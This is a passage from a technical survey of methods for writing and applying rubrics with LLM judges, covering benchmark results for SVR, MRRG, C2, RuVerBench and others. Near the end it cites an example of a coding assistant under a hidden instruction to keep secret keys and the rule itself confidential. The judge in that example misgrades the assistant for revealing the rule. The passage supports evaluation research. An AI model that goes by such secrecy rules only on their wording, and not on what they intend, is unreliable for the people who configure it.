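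Still, RRD improved GPT-4o by 6.7 points when GPT-4o saw only its own answers, and the full version improved Llama by 7.4 points. Based on these figures, I think better criteria account for around seven points of the JudgeBench gain, and most of GPT-4o's remaining gain comes from Gemini. Shen and colleagues could have tested this by showing the plain judge the same eight sample answers and letting it choose without a rubric, but they didn't run that control.

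Borrowed solutions should matter less for PPE's votes, since many chat prompts have no single correct answer. On those votes, RRD gained 6.6 points over the plain judge for GPT-4o and 4.0 for Llama. With over 10,000 pairs, both gains are far too large to be due to chance. As evidence that RRD's criteria bring a judge into closer agreement with people, they are stronger than the JudgeBench result, although the question about length remains open.

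### Five roles instead of one

Fu and colleagues avoid the problem of borrowed answers by using a single model for everything. Their method, Multi-Role Rubric Generation (MRRG), has the model answer the prompt once and then write five rubrics, each from the point of view of a different role:

- A user, who wants an answer they can act on without checking it elsewhere.
- An expert in the subject of the prompt, who looks for errors that a layperson would miss.
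- An educator, who cares whether the explanation builds understanding.
- An AI researcher, who considers how models reason and behave.
- A linguist, who looks at clarity and word choice.

Each role usually writes three to seven yes/no criteria and gives each a weight from 1 to 3. MRRG combines the criteria into one list and removes only exact duplicates. The same model then checks both answers against the list.

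The roles are meant to catch aspects of quality that a single general-purpose evaluator would overlook. One prompt asks for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. A single evaluator's rubric gives the most weight to listing all the companies, while the rubric from the five roles gives the most weight to acknowledging that this is impractical and setting a narrower scope. The MongoDB request in RubricBench needed the same kind of criterion.

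These are the results for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, in percent. The PPE scores are comparable only with each other.

| Rubric | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator, prompt alone | 52.3 | 56.5 | 43.3 |
| One evaluator, with a sample answer | 64.4 | 67.8 | 52.8 |
| Five roles, with a sample answer (MRRG) | 74.5 | 74.8 | 57.8 |

A single sample answer helps more than the five roles do on every benchmark, even though the judge model wrote it, not a stronger model. Perhaps answering the prompt first helps the model identify what a good answer needs. Some plain judges also do better when they generate their own answer before comparing two others.

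Five roles also produce more criteria than one evaluator, and the longer list might explain the gain. To test this, Fu and colleagues had a single evaluator write a rubric five times and pooled the results in the same way. With the small model Qwen2.5-3B, this raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 40.9% to 45.1%, while the five roles reached 55.1%. On RewardBench 2, repetition raised accuracy from 40.3% to 43.9%, while the five roles reached 51.2%. Repetition therefore explains only part of the gain, at least for this model. Fu and colleagues do not report this control for larger models.

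The control doesn't rule out a simpler benefit, that varied criteria break ties. Five versions of the same criterion tend to pass or fail together, so they leave more pairs tied than criteria about different qualities do. Even a criterion unrelated to quality would turn about half of the tied pairs into correct verdicts, which would raise scores considerably under the strict scoring that Fu and colleagues use on RewardBench 2. In another published example, a user asks "What is huli?" The single evaluator's rubric gives both answers the same score, while the five-role rubric favors the correct one because it also rewards wording that reflects the uncertain meaning.

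RRD removes overlapping criteria so that no quality counts twice, while MRRG keeps them on the grounds that a point several roles raise independently is probably important. When Fu and colleagues had a model merge similar criteria and remove conflicting ones, accuracy fell for every judge they tested. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, fell from 65.1% to 57.1% on JudgeBench, and the GPT-OSS models lost more than 12 points on both JudgeBench and RewardBench 2. The merging model may have discarded useful criteria, but a shorter list would also produce more ties.

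The main results do not include a judge without a rubric, so they show that MRRG writes better rubrics than its competitors but not whether a rubric helps GPT-OSS-120B. This model could score well without one because it reasons before it answers. Two other reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, scored 73% and 81% on JudgeBench without rubrics. MRRG's 74.8% may therefore be little better than GPT-OSS-120B's score without a rubric, or even worse.

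### Finding criteria by comparing answers

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) look for criteria in the differences between good answers. Their method scores a pool of answers with the current rubric, takes the top two, and asks a model what distinguishes them. The model adds that difference to the rubric or sharpens an existing criterion, and the process repeats. They designed it for reinforcement learning, where the model being trained soon produces answers that all meet an ordinary rubric, and the reward has to separate excellent answers from very good ones.

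Results for judging with *Chasing the Tail* vary a lot. In Shen and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, it reached 67.6% on JudgeBench and 66.4% on PPE's votes. Both scores were below RRD's, and the score on the votes was also slightly below the plain judge's. In Fu and colleagues' tests with GPT-OSS-120B, it did worse on JudgeBench and RewardBench 2 than a single evaluator with one sample answer. But in Yang and colleagues' tests, it did better than RRD, averaging 76.0% against 71.6% over nine test sets. Each of these papers reports that its own new method came first. The rankings evidently depend on the models and settings, and a method's score in the paper that introduced it is probably an overestimate.

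*Rubrics on Trial* also tests each proposed criterion before accepting it. A model first writes an answer that meets the criterion, then edits it as little as possible so that it fails. If a second model prefers the original, the criterion might be useful. This test is too easy to pass, because the edit may simply damage the answer. Suppose the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the proposed criterion requires at least two reasoning steps. Deleting the steps leaves a bare "29", which looks worse.

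The method therefore runs a second test in the opposite direction. A model writes the best answer it can, such as "29 is the only option not divisible by 3", that fails the criterion, and then edits that answer to meet it. Adding steps doesn't improve the answer in this example, so the method rejects the criterion. A criterion enters the rubric only if meeting it produces the better answer in both tests.

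Yang and colleagues also show why it helps to test criteria on answers instead of having a model read them. They added a plausible but harmful criterion to human-written rubrics from RubricBench and asked models whether the original or the altered rubric was better. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite chose correctly 36% of the time from the text of the rubrics and 77% of the time from answers written to satisfy them. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 72% and 84%.

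The full method averaged 79.2% over the nine sets, compared with 71.1% for prompt-only rubrics. The gain was 27.5 points on JudgeBench's reasoning pairs but only 5 on RM-Bench's chat pairs, so much of it may again come from solutions supplied in the rubric. In the prime-number example, the rubric includes the criterion "Select (C) 29." DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the criteria and compared the test answers, while the weaker GPT-4.1-mini applied the finished rubric. The results don't include a judge working without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Flash would be the most useful one to add, since its own preferences decide which criteria are kept.

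Tkachenko and colleagues' method, Rubricon, searches for missing criteria by having a model write deliberately bad answers whose defects the current rubric might miss. A reviewer that hasn't seen the rubric lists the defects, and these become new criteria. This step helped more than any other in the first round of refinement, raising the average rank correlation with scores based on expert-written rubrics from 0.362 to 0.388. After two full rounds, Rubricon reached 0.428, compared with 0.393 for RRD.

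But this closer match to expert rubrics hardly changed agreement with the labels in RubricBench. Rubricon's agreement was 59.8%, statistically indistinguishable from RRD's 58.7% and from the 59.3% of a general-purpose coding agent with no restrictions on how it built the rubric.

All of these methods repeat their work for every new prompt, which takes a lot of compute. *GenRubric* (2026) instead trains a model to write good rubrics from unlabeled prompts. It generates answers from different rubrics for the same prompt and favors rubrics whose answers also score well under the other rubrics. This avoids preference data, but it could also reward a blind spot that all the model's rubrics share.

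### Borrowing from human rubrics

*RubricRAG* also uses no preference labels, but it needs a collection of human-written rubrics. For a new prompt, it finds similar prompts in the collection and gives their rubrics as examples to the model that writes the new rubric. On health questions from HealthBench, which have rubrics written by physicians, the fairly small model Qwen3-14B wrote rubrics using 20 examples per prompt. A judge scored answers with these rubrics and with the physicians' rubrics. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.545, compared with 0.466 when the examples were chosen at random and 0.426 with no examples.

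The examples made the rubrics more specific. One question comes from someone in labor at a rural health post that can't perform surgery. Without examples, the model wrote mostly general criteria about urgency and safety. With them, it added practical points such as monitoring the mother and baby while they wait for transport. They also made the rubrics more repetitive. The rubrics often rewarded answers that advised a transfer and separately penalized answers that didn't, which counts the same point twice.

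*RubricRAG* also found that its rubrics separated good answers from bad ones better than rubrics written without examples. The test was easy because the bad answers came from a model that had to follow rubrics for unrelated questions. No comparable test exists for RewardBench 2, JudgeBench or PPE, where both answers usually address the question and the retrieved rubrics would have to capture much smaller differences.

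## Learning criteria from preference data

A model can compare the two answers in a preference pair, infer why people preferred one, and turn that reason into a criterion for judging other pairs. Without preference labels, a rubric writer has to guess which differences between answers matter to people.

### Criteria that separate close answers

A model asked what makes a good answer tends to list qualities such as clarity and completeness, which both answers in a difficult pair usually have. Sun and colleagues argue that this is why self-generated rubrics do badly on RubricBench. If two answers about a medicine are both clear and thorough, but only one warns against taking it with alcohol, the useful criterion is whether an answer gives that warning.

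The Support Vector Rubrics (SVR) method is named after the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points using the boundary with the widest possible margin. Only the points nearest the boundary, the support vectors, determine its position. SVR likewise concentrates on preference pairs that its current criteria get wrong or barely get right.

### How Support Vector Rubrics works

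Sun and colleagues take 36,591 training pairs from HelpSteer3, a large collection of human choices between chatbot answers (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference*). For each pair, they give GPT-OSS-120B the prompt, both answers and the human choice, and it generates two to six criteria that the winning answer meets better. Merging near-duplicates leaves SVR with a bank of about 1,000 reusable criteria, such as "provides exactly the number of items requested" and "is in the same language as the user's query".

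For each criterion, the judge decides whether answers A and B each pass and names the better one on that criterion. The comparison score $z_i$ starts at 1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes, and 0 otherwise. SVR then adds 0.25 if the judge named A and subtracts 0.25 if it named B. Because the judge must always name a better answer, the score can still favor one answer when both pass.

Few criteria suit any given prompt, so a small neural network, the selector, looks at the words and two-word phrases in the prompt and divides a total weight of 1 among the criteria. Most get exactly zero. The margin between the answers is

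$$F(x, A, B) = \sum_{i} \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i(x, A, B)$$

where $\alpha_i(x)$ is the selector's weight for criterion $i$ on prompt $x$, and $w_i$ is the criterion's general importance, which is the same for every prompt and never negative. A wins if $F$ is positive.

For example, a frustrated user asks for five ways to fix a printer. The selector gives 0.6 to "exactly the number of items requested" (importance 2) and 0.4 to "friendly tone" (importance 1). Response A lists five fixes and response B lists seven, so A scores 1.25 on the first criterion. Both are friendly, but B is slightly warmer, so A scores −0.25 on tone. The margin is 0.6 × 2 × 1.25 − 0.4 × 1 × 0.25 = 1.4, so A wins.

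Training adjusts the selector and the importance weights together to reduce $\log(1 + e^{-F})$, where $F$ is the winner's margin over the loser. This penalty is 1.31 for a margin of −1, 0.69 for a tie and 0.13 for a margin of 2. A further penalty discourages the selector from choosing criteria with similar wording. SVR then improves the bank over three rounds:

1. It fits the selector and weights to the current bank.
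2. It prunes the bank, keeping a criterion only if it has enough weight, if the selector uses it often enough, or if it applies to enough hard pairs. It also drops near-duplicates.
3. It finds the hard pairs, those on which the winner's margin is at most 0.2.
4. For each hard pair, the model writes a near-miss, an answer that looks plausible but is worse than the winner in some substantive way. SVR keeps whichever losing answer, original or synthetic, comes closest to beating the winner.
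5. The model proposes new criteria from the hard pairs and near-misses, and the next round begins. The last round stops after pruning.

No person checks that the near-misses really are worse, so those labels record the model's opinion.

To judge a new pair, SVR ranks the criteria by $\alpha_i w_i$ and keeps the top six. If the selector gives weight to fewer than six, SVR fills the remaining places with criteria worded differently from those already chosen, each with a weight of 1. SVR chooses and weights the criteria before the judge sees the answers. Training takes about 20 GPU-hours, and afterward no rubric has to be generated for each prompt. When Sun and colleagues reran RRD on RubricBench, building its rubrics required 273,232 checks of sample answers.

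### Results on RubricBench

The table gives accuracy in percent with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge.

| Domain | No rubric | Self-generated | SVR | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 44.6 | 54.7 | 81.8 | 80.6 |
| Instruction following | 69.4 | 69.4 | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| STEM | 60.8 | 64.4 | 82.4 | 83.6 |
| Coding | 58.7 | 59.0 | 83.4 | 86.4 |
| Safety | 60.0 | 48.8 | 83.8 | 92.5 |
| **All pairs** | 55.2 | 59.0 | 82.8 | 83.1 |

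SVR narrows the rubric gap from 24.1 points to 0.3. The learned criteria also work for judges that weren't used in training. With the same bank and selector, accuracy was 77.4% for GPT-OSS-20B, 80.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 80.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 82.4% for Qwen3.5-397B. Each judge was at least 18 points more accurate than it was without a rubric. Sun and colleagues measured the 0.3-point gap only for GPT-OSS-120B, the one judge they tested with the human rubrics.

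They also changed one part of SVR at a time.

| Change to SVR | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.8 |
| Ask what makes a good answer, not what separates the pair | 73.5 |
| Write new criteria from all pairs, not just hard ones | 77.6 |
| Leave out the synthetic near-misses | 79.0 |
| Drop the penalty for similar criteria | 81.1 |
| Give the top six criteria equal weight | 64.3 |
| Judge each answer separately | 79.7 |

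Criteria that separate close answers outperform criteria that describe good answers by 9.3 points. But even the descriptive criteria beat self-generated rubrics by 14.5 points once SVR selects and weights them, so the switch to separating close answers explains less than half of the total gain over self-generated rubrics.

The learned weights matter most to accuracy, which was 81.5% with only the top criterion for each prompt and 64.3% with six equally weighted criteria. If the other five were no better than coin tosses, equal weighting would give about 60%, which suggests that they are only slightly better than chance. On a typical pair, then, a single criterion provides nearly all the useful information, and the learned weights keep the others from outvoting it.

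### Why 0.3 points does not make them equivalent

The 0.3-point gap on RubricBench is a difference of three pairs. SVR was right and the human rubrics wrong on 152 pairs, and the reverse was true on 155. The gap therefore has a standard error of 1.5 points, so either kind of rubric could be about three points better. Six criteria was also the best of the seven settings Sun and colleagues tried on RubricBench, and the worst would have left a gap of 1.9 points.

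Although the human rubrics and SVR are equally accurate, the judge model gives different verdicts under them on 26.8% of the pairs. It is wrong under both on 42 pairs, compared with the 33 expected if the errors were unrelated. That is surprisingly little overlap for the same model on the same pairs, since some pairs should be difficult under any rubric.

Some of SVR's errors come from criteria missing from its bank. One user asks for help polishing a Chinese self-introduction for graduate school. SVR ranks an answer that suggests improvements in neat bullet points above one that rewrites the text, because the bank has no criterion for whether the answer did the task. When another user pastes 29 numbers without saying what they are, SVR ranks a confident calculation above a question about what the user wants, although under the human rubric the answer should ask for clarification.

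Safety is a larger omission. Wang and colleagues filtered potentially unsafe prompts and answers out of HelpSteer3, so SVR had few examples of good refusals to learn from, and only 33 of its 1,024 criteria concern safety. The 8.7-point difference on RubricBench's safety pairs comes from just seven of about 80 pairs, but SVR also lowered the judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2's safety prompts, from 83.3% to 72.4%.

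SVR may also have learned from material used in the test. HelpSteer3 supplied some of RubricBench's pairs, and Sun and colleagues removed only training examples that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark. They don't specify whether they compared only the prompts. If they did, a prompt of fewer than 13 words could appear in both sets. Even without shared pairs, the same annotation guidelines and answers from the same models could make the HelpSteer3 part of RubricBench easier for SVR.

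However, the results by category suggest that overlap isn't the main explanation. SVR gets seven fewer pairs right than the human rubrics in the categories that seem to come from HelpSteer3 (general, STEM and code), but 11 more in those that seem to come from PPE. Seven of those 11 are among PPE's user votes. This hints that learned criteria may predict ordinary users' choices at least as well as human-written ones, although a difference of seven pairs could easily be luck.

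SVR gained 27.6 points over the plain judge on RubricBench but far less on the other benchmarks. Across the parts of RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench that Sun and colleagues tested, SVR averaged 87.2% and the plain judge 87.0%. They explain that a plain judge already does well there, which leaves little room to improve. That may not fully explain the difference, because on RM-Bench's hard subset, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, the plain judge was wrong on 18% of the pairs and SVR gained just 2.1 points.

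The criteria SVR selects don't explain the difference either. Coding and STEM make up nearly half of RubricBench, yet coding criteria account for only 32 of the 45,693 selections Sun and colleagues count, and STEM criteria for two. Safety criteria account for about a third. It is unclear how criteria from other domains raise accuracy on coding pairs from 59% to 83%. Another team should reproduce the 82.8% result, preferably with a bank of criteria learned from data unrelated to RubricBench, before anyone treats it as evidence of near-human performance in general.

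### Training models to write and apply rubrics

SVR learns which existing criteria to use, while other methods train a model to write a new rubric for each prompt. *OpenRubrics* does this by imitation. A model is given a prompt and its ranked answers, and writes two kinds of criteria: hard rules, which state explicit requirements such as "fewer than two paragraphs", and principles, which describe qualities such as originality. The same model then applies the rubric to the pair and discards it if the lower-ranked answer wins. The remaining rubrics become training examples for Rubric-RM, which combines a model that writes a rubric from the prompt alone with a judge that applies it.

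The filter passes any rubric that reproduces the annotator's label, even if the annotator had a different reason for the choice. For example, if an annotator prefers an answer for its accuracy and that answer is also shorter, a rubric that rewards brevity will pass. Training on thousands of pairs should reduce the effect of such coincidences, but it can't correct a systematic bias in the labels.

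Without training, Qwen3-8B averaged 57.7% accuracy across ten test sets when it wrote and applied rubrics. Training raised the average to 70.1%. On the HelpSteer3 test, which records human annotators' choices, accuracy rose from 60.8% to 67.0%. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite reached 70.3% on the same test without a rubric.

At that stage, the writer's training does not depend on whether the judge can use its rubrics. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) connects the two in a method called Rubric-ARM, which starts with imitation and then alternates between two steps. One step holds the writer fixed and rewards the judge for picking the labeled answer and following the required format. The other holds the judge fixed and rewards the writer when its rubric leads the judge to the labeled answer.

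Rubric-ARM trains the judge before the rubric writer because a poor judge would misapply good rubrics and penalize the writer for them. Reversing the order lowered average accuracy from 74.8% to 72.4%. With the original order, Rubric-ARM averaged 4.7 points above Rubric-RM and reached 69.8% on HelpSteer3.

These gains didn't carry over to RubricBench, where Rubric-ARM scored 48.6% in Sun and colleagues' tests. GPT-OSS-120B scored 52.0% with Rubric-ARM's rubrics and 55.2% without a rubric. A rubric writer trained to help its own judge on familiar kinds of pairs evidently won't necessarily write useful criteria for difficult ones.

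*CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the rubric writer see the two answers its rubric will help to judge. To make training examples, a large model first analyzes each answer separately, quoting passages as evidence, and then writes a short rubric from the differences. A smaller model learns to write rubrics from 3,000 of these examples. With its rubrics, an untrained Qwen3-8B judge averaged 85.8% across RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, compared with 76.4% without a rubric. Skipping the separate analysis reduced the average to 79.0%.

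A rubric writer that sees both answers can include criteria that nobody would think of from the prompt alone. In one example, a user asks for an executive summary of a company's website, and the longer answer stops in the middle of a sentence. The rubric requires a complete summary "without being cut off mid-sentence". But the writer can also decide which answer it prefers and then write criteria to justify the choice, so CDRRM's accuracy may reflect the writer's own judgment of the pair as much as the quality of its criteria. RubricBench's annotators worked from the prompt alone so that they couldn't fit their criteria to a preferred answer.

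### Seventy pairs and no training

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, show how little preference data a reusable rubric may need. In their method, Auto-Rubric, a model writes criteria to explain one preference pair, tests whether they pick the right answer, and revises them up to ten times if they don't. The method then selects criteria that differ from one another. It represents each criterion as a vector that captures its meaning, and looks for a set with a high coding rate:

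$$C = \frac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|}E^\top E\right)$$

The columns of $E$ are the vectors, $|R|$ is the number of criteria, and $\varepsilon$ is set to 0.5. For one criterion with a vector of length 1, $C$ is 0.80. Adding an exact copy leaves it at 0.80, while adding an unrelated criterion raises it to 1.10. The method stops when new criteria no longer raise $C$ enough.

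In testing, the method stopped after 70 pairs with about 60 criteria, which a model then organized under five headings. With this rubric, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 74.4% to 80.9% on RewardBench 2 and from 73.1% to 75.7% on JudgeBench. Its RewardBench 2 score is also higher than the 78.2% of a Skywork reward model trained on 26 million pairs. But most of that accuracy came from Qwen3-8B's earlier training, and the 70 pairs added only 6.5 points.

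A good prompt written by people can work as well as learned criteria. On JudgeBench, the same model scored 78.6% with an existing prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark, nearly three points higher than with the learned rubric. That difference is about ten pairs, so it could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to prefer the learned criteria on JudgeBench.

### Learning when to ignore a rubric

Even a model trained to write rubrics sometimes writes a bad one, so in *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) train the judge to recognize bad rubrics. To measure how much rubric quality matters, they first used 300 difficult pairs for which Qwen3-8B had written both good and bad rubrics, as rated by GPT-5. A Qwen3-8B judge scored 61.0% without a rubric, 74.7% with the good ones and 49.3% with the bad ones. GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on whether they separated the better answer from the worse, so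 some of this difference follows from the definition of a good rubric.

C2 needs no such ratings for training. It measures how a rubric $r$ changes the judge's confidence in the labeled answer:

$$m(r) = \log p(\text{labeled answer} \mid r) - \log p(\text{other answer} \mid r)$$

A positive margin means the judge favors the labeled answer. Let $m(r)$ be the margin with rubric $r$, and $m_\emptyset$ the margin without a rubric. A rubric is helpful if $m(r) > \max(0, m_\emptyset)$ and misleading if $m(r) < \min(0, m_\emptyset)$. For example, if the margin without a rubric is 0.5, a rubric that raises it to 1.2 is helpful, and one that lowers it to −0.4 is misleading. A rubric that lowers it to 0.3 is neither, because the judge still favors the labeled answer, but by a smaller margin.

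The model wrote 16 rubrics for each of 5,000 pairs, and C2 kept the most helpful and the most misleading. For 93% of the pairs, Qwen3-8B wrote at least one helpful rubric, which led it to the right answer, and at least one misleading rubric, which led it to the wrong one.

The writer learns to prefer the helpful rubrics. The judge learns to label each rubric helpful or misleading before choosing an answer. If it labels the rubric misleading, it judges the pair again without a rubric. The table compares C2 with a Qwen3-8B judge trained on the same preferences but without rubrics. Scores are percentages, and the RewardBench 2 scores exclude Ties.

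| Judge and rubric | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained judge, no rubric | 67.6 | 60.1 | 81.3 |
| Trained judge, self-generated rubric | 69.4 | 60.8 | 81.3 |
| Trained judge, rubric from Qwen3-32B | 73.9 | 63.9 | 84.6 |
| C2 | 71.0 | 63.5 | 87.8 |

C2 does best on RM-Bench, where it beats even the use of rubrics from a model four times larger. Its advantage on RewardBench 2 is less impressive, because Qwen3-8B scored 69.7% there before this training. With Tulu3-8B, a weaker model, C2 averaged 58.3% over four benchmarks, compared with 55.0% without rubrics and 70.4% with rubrics from Qwen3-32B, so learning to distrust bad rubrics did not make up for the model's limited ability to write good ones.

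C2 limits the damage from bad rubrics. When Kawabata and Sugawara raised the share of bad rubrics from 10% to 90%, the ordinary trained judge fell from 73% to 52%, while C2 fell from 76% to 70%. This would be useful wherever nobody checks the rubrics.

### The human work that remains

None of these methods requires people to write rubrics, but all of them need preference labels.

| Method | Training pairs | Source of the labels | Writer sees the answers being judged |
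|---|---|---|---|
| SVR | 36,591 | human annotators | no |
| Auto-Rubric | 70 | human annotators or GPT-4 | no |
| Rubric-RM, Rubric-ARM | up to about 35,600 | a mixture of people, models and programs | no |
| CDRRM | 3,000 for the writer | the same mixture | yes |
| C2 | 5,000 | GPT-4 | yes |

For HelpSteer3, more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions compared answers to over 40,000 prompts. Three to five people judged each pair, which makes at least 120,000 choices. STEM annotators needed a relevant degree, and coding annotators needed software engineering experience. Collecting these choices took far more work than writing RubricBench's 1,147 rubrics, but SVR can apply what it learns from them to any number of new prompts. Annotators also wrote a sentence or two to explain each choice. SVR doesn't use these explanations and has a model infer the reasons instead.

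The written instructions given to annotators also influence the labels. Wang and colleagues told annotators to penalize answers in the wrong language, and to check whether code had enough comments and followed established style. SVR's bank includes a criterion about answering in the user's language, and 118 of its 159 coding criteria concern format. Some of SVR's apparent findings about human preferences may therefore reflect the annotation guidelines.

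The labels also leave out much of the disagreement between people. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. The remaining ratings have a weighted kappa of 0.89, a measure of agreement that counts larger disagreements more heavily. Criteria learned from these pairs should capture what most annotators agree on, but they can't show where users' preferences differ.

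GPT-4's labels cost much less than human labels, and Xie and colleagues found little difference between the rubrics learned from each. With Qwen3-8B, rubrics learned from human labels averaged 84.6% over four benchmarks, compared with 84.4% for those learned from GPT-4's labels. However, two of the four benchmarks, JudgeBench and RewardBench 2, don't record people's preferences. A comparison on PPE's user votes would show whether human labels make a judge agree more with people, but Xie and colleagues didn't run one.

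## Deciding whether a response meets a criterion

Even with human-written rubrics, judges got no more than about 85% of RubricBench's pairs right, and people using the same rubrics did better than Gemini. Some of the judges' remaining errors therefore probably come from how they apply a rubric rather than from its content.

### Errors with correct rubrics

Zhang and colleagues describe four kinds of error that judges make with correct human rubrics. They give an example of each kind but don't report how common each is.

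A judge can err by treating a requirement as optional. For example, a user has code that places planets at random and wants them spaced further apart. The rubric requires a complete replacement function that the user can paste in. Answer A provides one, while answer B provides only a patch and a separate alternative. The judge notes that B is incomplete but still chooses it for its better explanation.

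Judges also change the priorities the rubric's writers intended. For a story about a struggling quarterback, one rubric requires a real NFL player and a screenplay format. Response A is a screenplay about an invented player. Response B names a real quarterback but puts him in college football, and it isn't a screenplay. The judge decides that both fail the NFL requirement and picks A because it meets four of the five criteria. Zhang and colleagues count this as an error, but many rubric judges weight criteria equally by design. They suggest that explicit weights, or separating hard requirements from soft ones, might help.

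In a question about hydration, both answers meet every criterion, and the judge breaks the tie by adding a criterion about healthy drinking habits. It had to choose A or B, and the rubric provided no basis for choosing. In the last case, the MongoDB request, neither converter works and the judge picks the one that compiles. Zhang and colleagues call this resistance to rejection, but the judge had no option to reject both answers.

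In most of these cases the judge checked the individual criteria correctly but then chose the wrong answer. RubricBench can't show how often the checks are wrong, because it labels pairs of answers, not individual criteria.

### Verdicts on instruction following

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,486 such labels in *RUBRICEVAL*. Each case consists of an instruction, a model's answer and one criterion that people wrote or checked, and the judge decides whether the answer meets the criterion.

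Models supplied most of the labels. Four judges first checked each answer against its whole list of criteria, and the researchers dropped every criterion on which all four agreed. The same judges then checked the remaining criteria one at a time. If they now agreed, the case went into the Easy set. If they still disagreed, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read their arguments, and the case went into the Hard set if both reached the same verdict.

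The scores are balanced accuracies:

$$\text{BAcc} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{met criteria judged met}}{\text{all met criteria}} + \frac{\text{unmet criteria judged unmet}}{\text{all unmet criteria}}\right)$$

A judge that marks every criterion as met scores 50%, regardless of how many criteria the responses meet. The table gives some of the results in percent.

| Judge | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
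| o3 | – | 84.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.6 | 75.9 |
| o3-mini | 87.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9 | 63.9 |
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 56.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | – |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o are barely better than guessing on the Hard set. They may do better on ordinary criteria, since the Hard set contains only cases on which four capable judges disagreed twice.

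Errors in the labels also limit how high a judge can score. When two people checked 160 cases from both sets, they agreed with 85% of the labels. A judge that always agreed with people would therefore score only about 85%, and o3 and Gemini 3 Pro are already close to that. o3 also has an unfair advantage on the Hard set because it helped label those cases.

Pan and colleagues report the accuracy of four judges by type of criterion. All four had trouble deciding whether an answer kept to an assigned role (71% to 82%). Format and structure were also difficult (67% to 86%), as were criteria about staying on topic, completing the task and general quality. Tone seems more subjective than format but was, if anything, slightly easier to judge (79% to 87%), possibly because the labeling procedure removed the simplest format checks, on which the first four judges would have agreed. Weaknesses also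 varied by judge, with GPT-4o right on 61% of criteria about the order of items and GPT-OSS-120B right on 95%.

### Verdicts on reports and coding sessions

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used human labels throughout. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 cases in which a judge checks one criterion against a long piece of work by an AI system. Of these, 1,615 involve research reports, which average 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words), and 843 involve records of coding sessions, which average 49,400.

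Two groups of annotators labeled every case independently. They agreed on 90.4% of cases, with a kappa of 0.81, and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. The researchers had already removed criteria that nobody could verify, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date given. Everyday rubrics contain such criteria, so judges may do worse outside the benchmark.

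The scores are again balanced accuracies in percent, here averaged over four types of criterion. Balanced accuracy matters for the coding sessions, which met 698 of the 843 criteria, because a judge that marked every criterion as met would have an ordinary accuracy of 83%.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
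| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best judge in each domain is about as accurate as the annotators. If anything, the comparison favors the annotators, because wherever the two groups agreed, their verdict became the correct answer. Llama-3.1-8B was the worst of the 18 judges in both domains.

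In the reports, judges had more trouble with reasoning and factual content than with format or numbers. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 95.1% on format and 86.4% on logic. In the coding sessions, the hardest criteria were about using tools and following system and project rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8% on planning but only 72.1% on tools. The tool scores are rough because they rest on only about 92 cases. If the share of unmet cases is the same as in the coding set overall, about 16 are unmet, and each of those accounts for three points of the tool score.

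A judge can answer a related question instead of the one it was asked, as in an example Peng and colleagues adapted from a real case. A hidden instruction tells a coding assistant never to reveal secret keys and never to mention this rule. A user asks for a key, and the assistant refuses, explaining that the workspace has a strict rule against exposing secrets. The criterion is that the assistant doesn't quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. The judge passes the answer because the assistant kept the key secret, even though it revealed the rule.

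Peng and colleagues found two main kinds of error. Judges accept partial evidence as enough, and they add requirements that aren't in the criterion. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected a report that described a filter for copied code because the report didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard.

Smaller judges do much worse than larger ones on the coding sessions, but they may be good enough for simpler work. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, reports that a lightweight model grades code patches against rubrics nearly as well as a frontier model. A patch is usually much shorter than a full session record. Scale Labs also uses the total scores to rank patches, and a ranking can stay the same even when some verdicts are wrong.

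Short answers aren't always easy to check, though. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three inexpensive current judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on yes/no criteria for students' chemistry answers and chatbots' replies about health. The three agreed with the human label between 70% and 80% of the time.

### One criterion at a time

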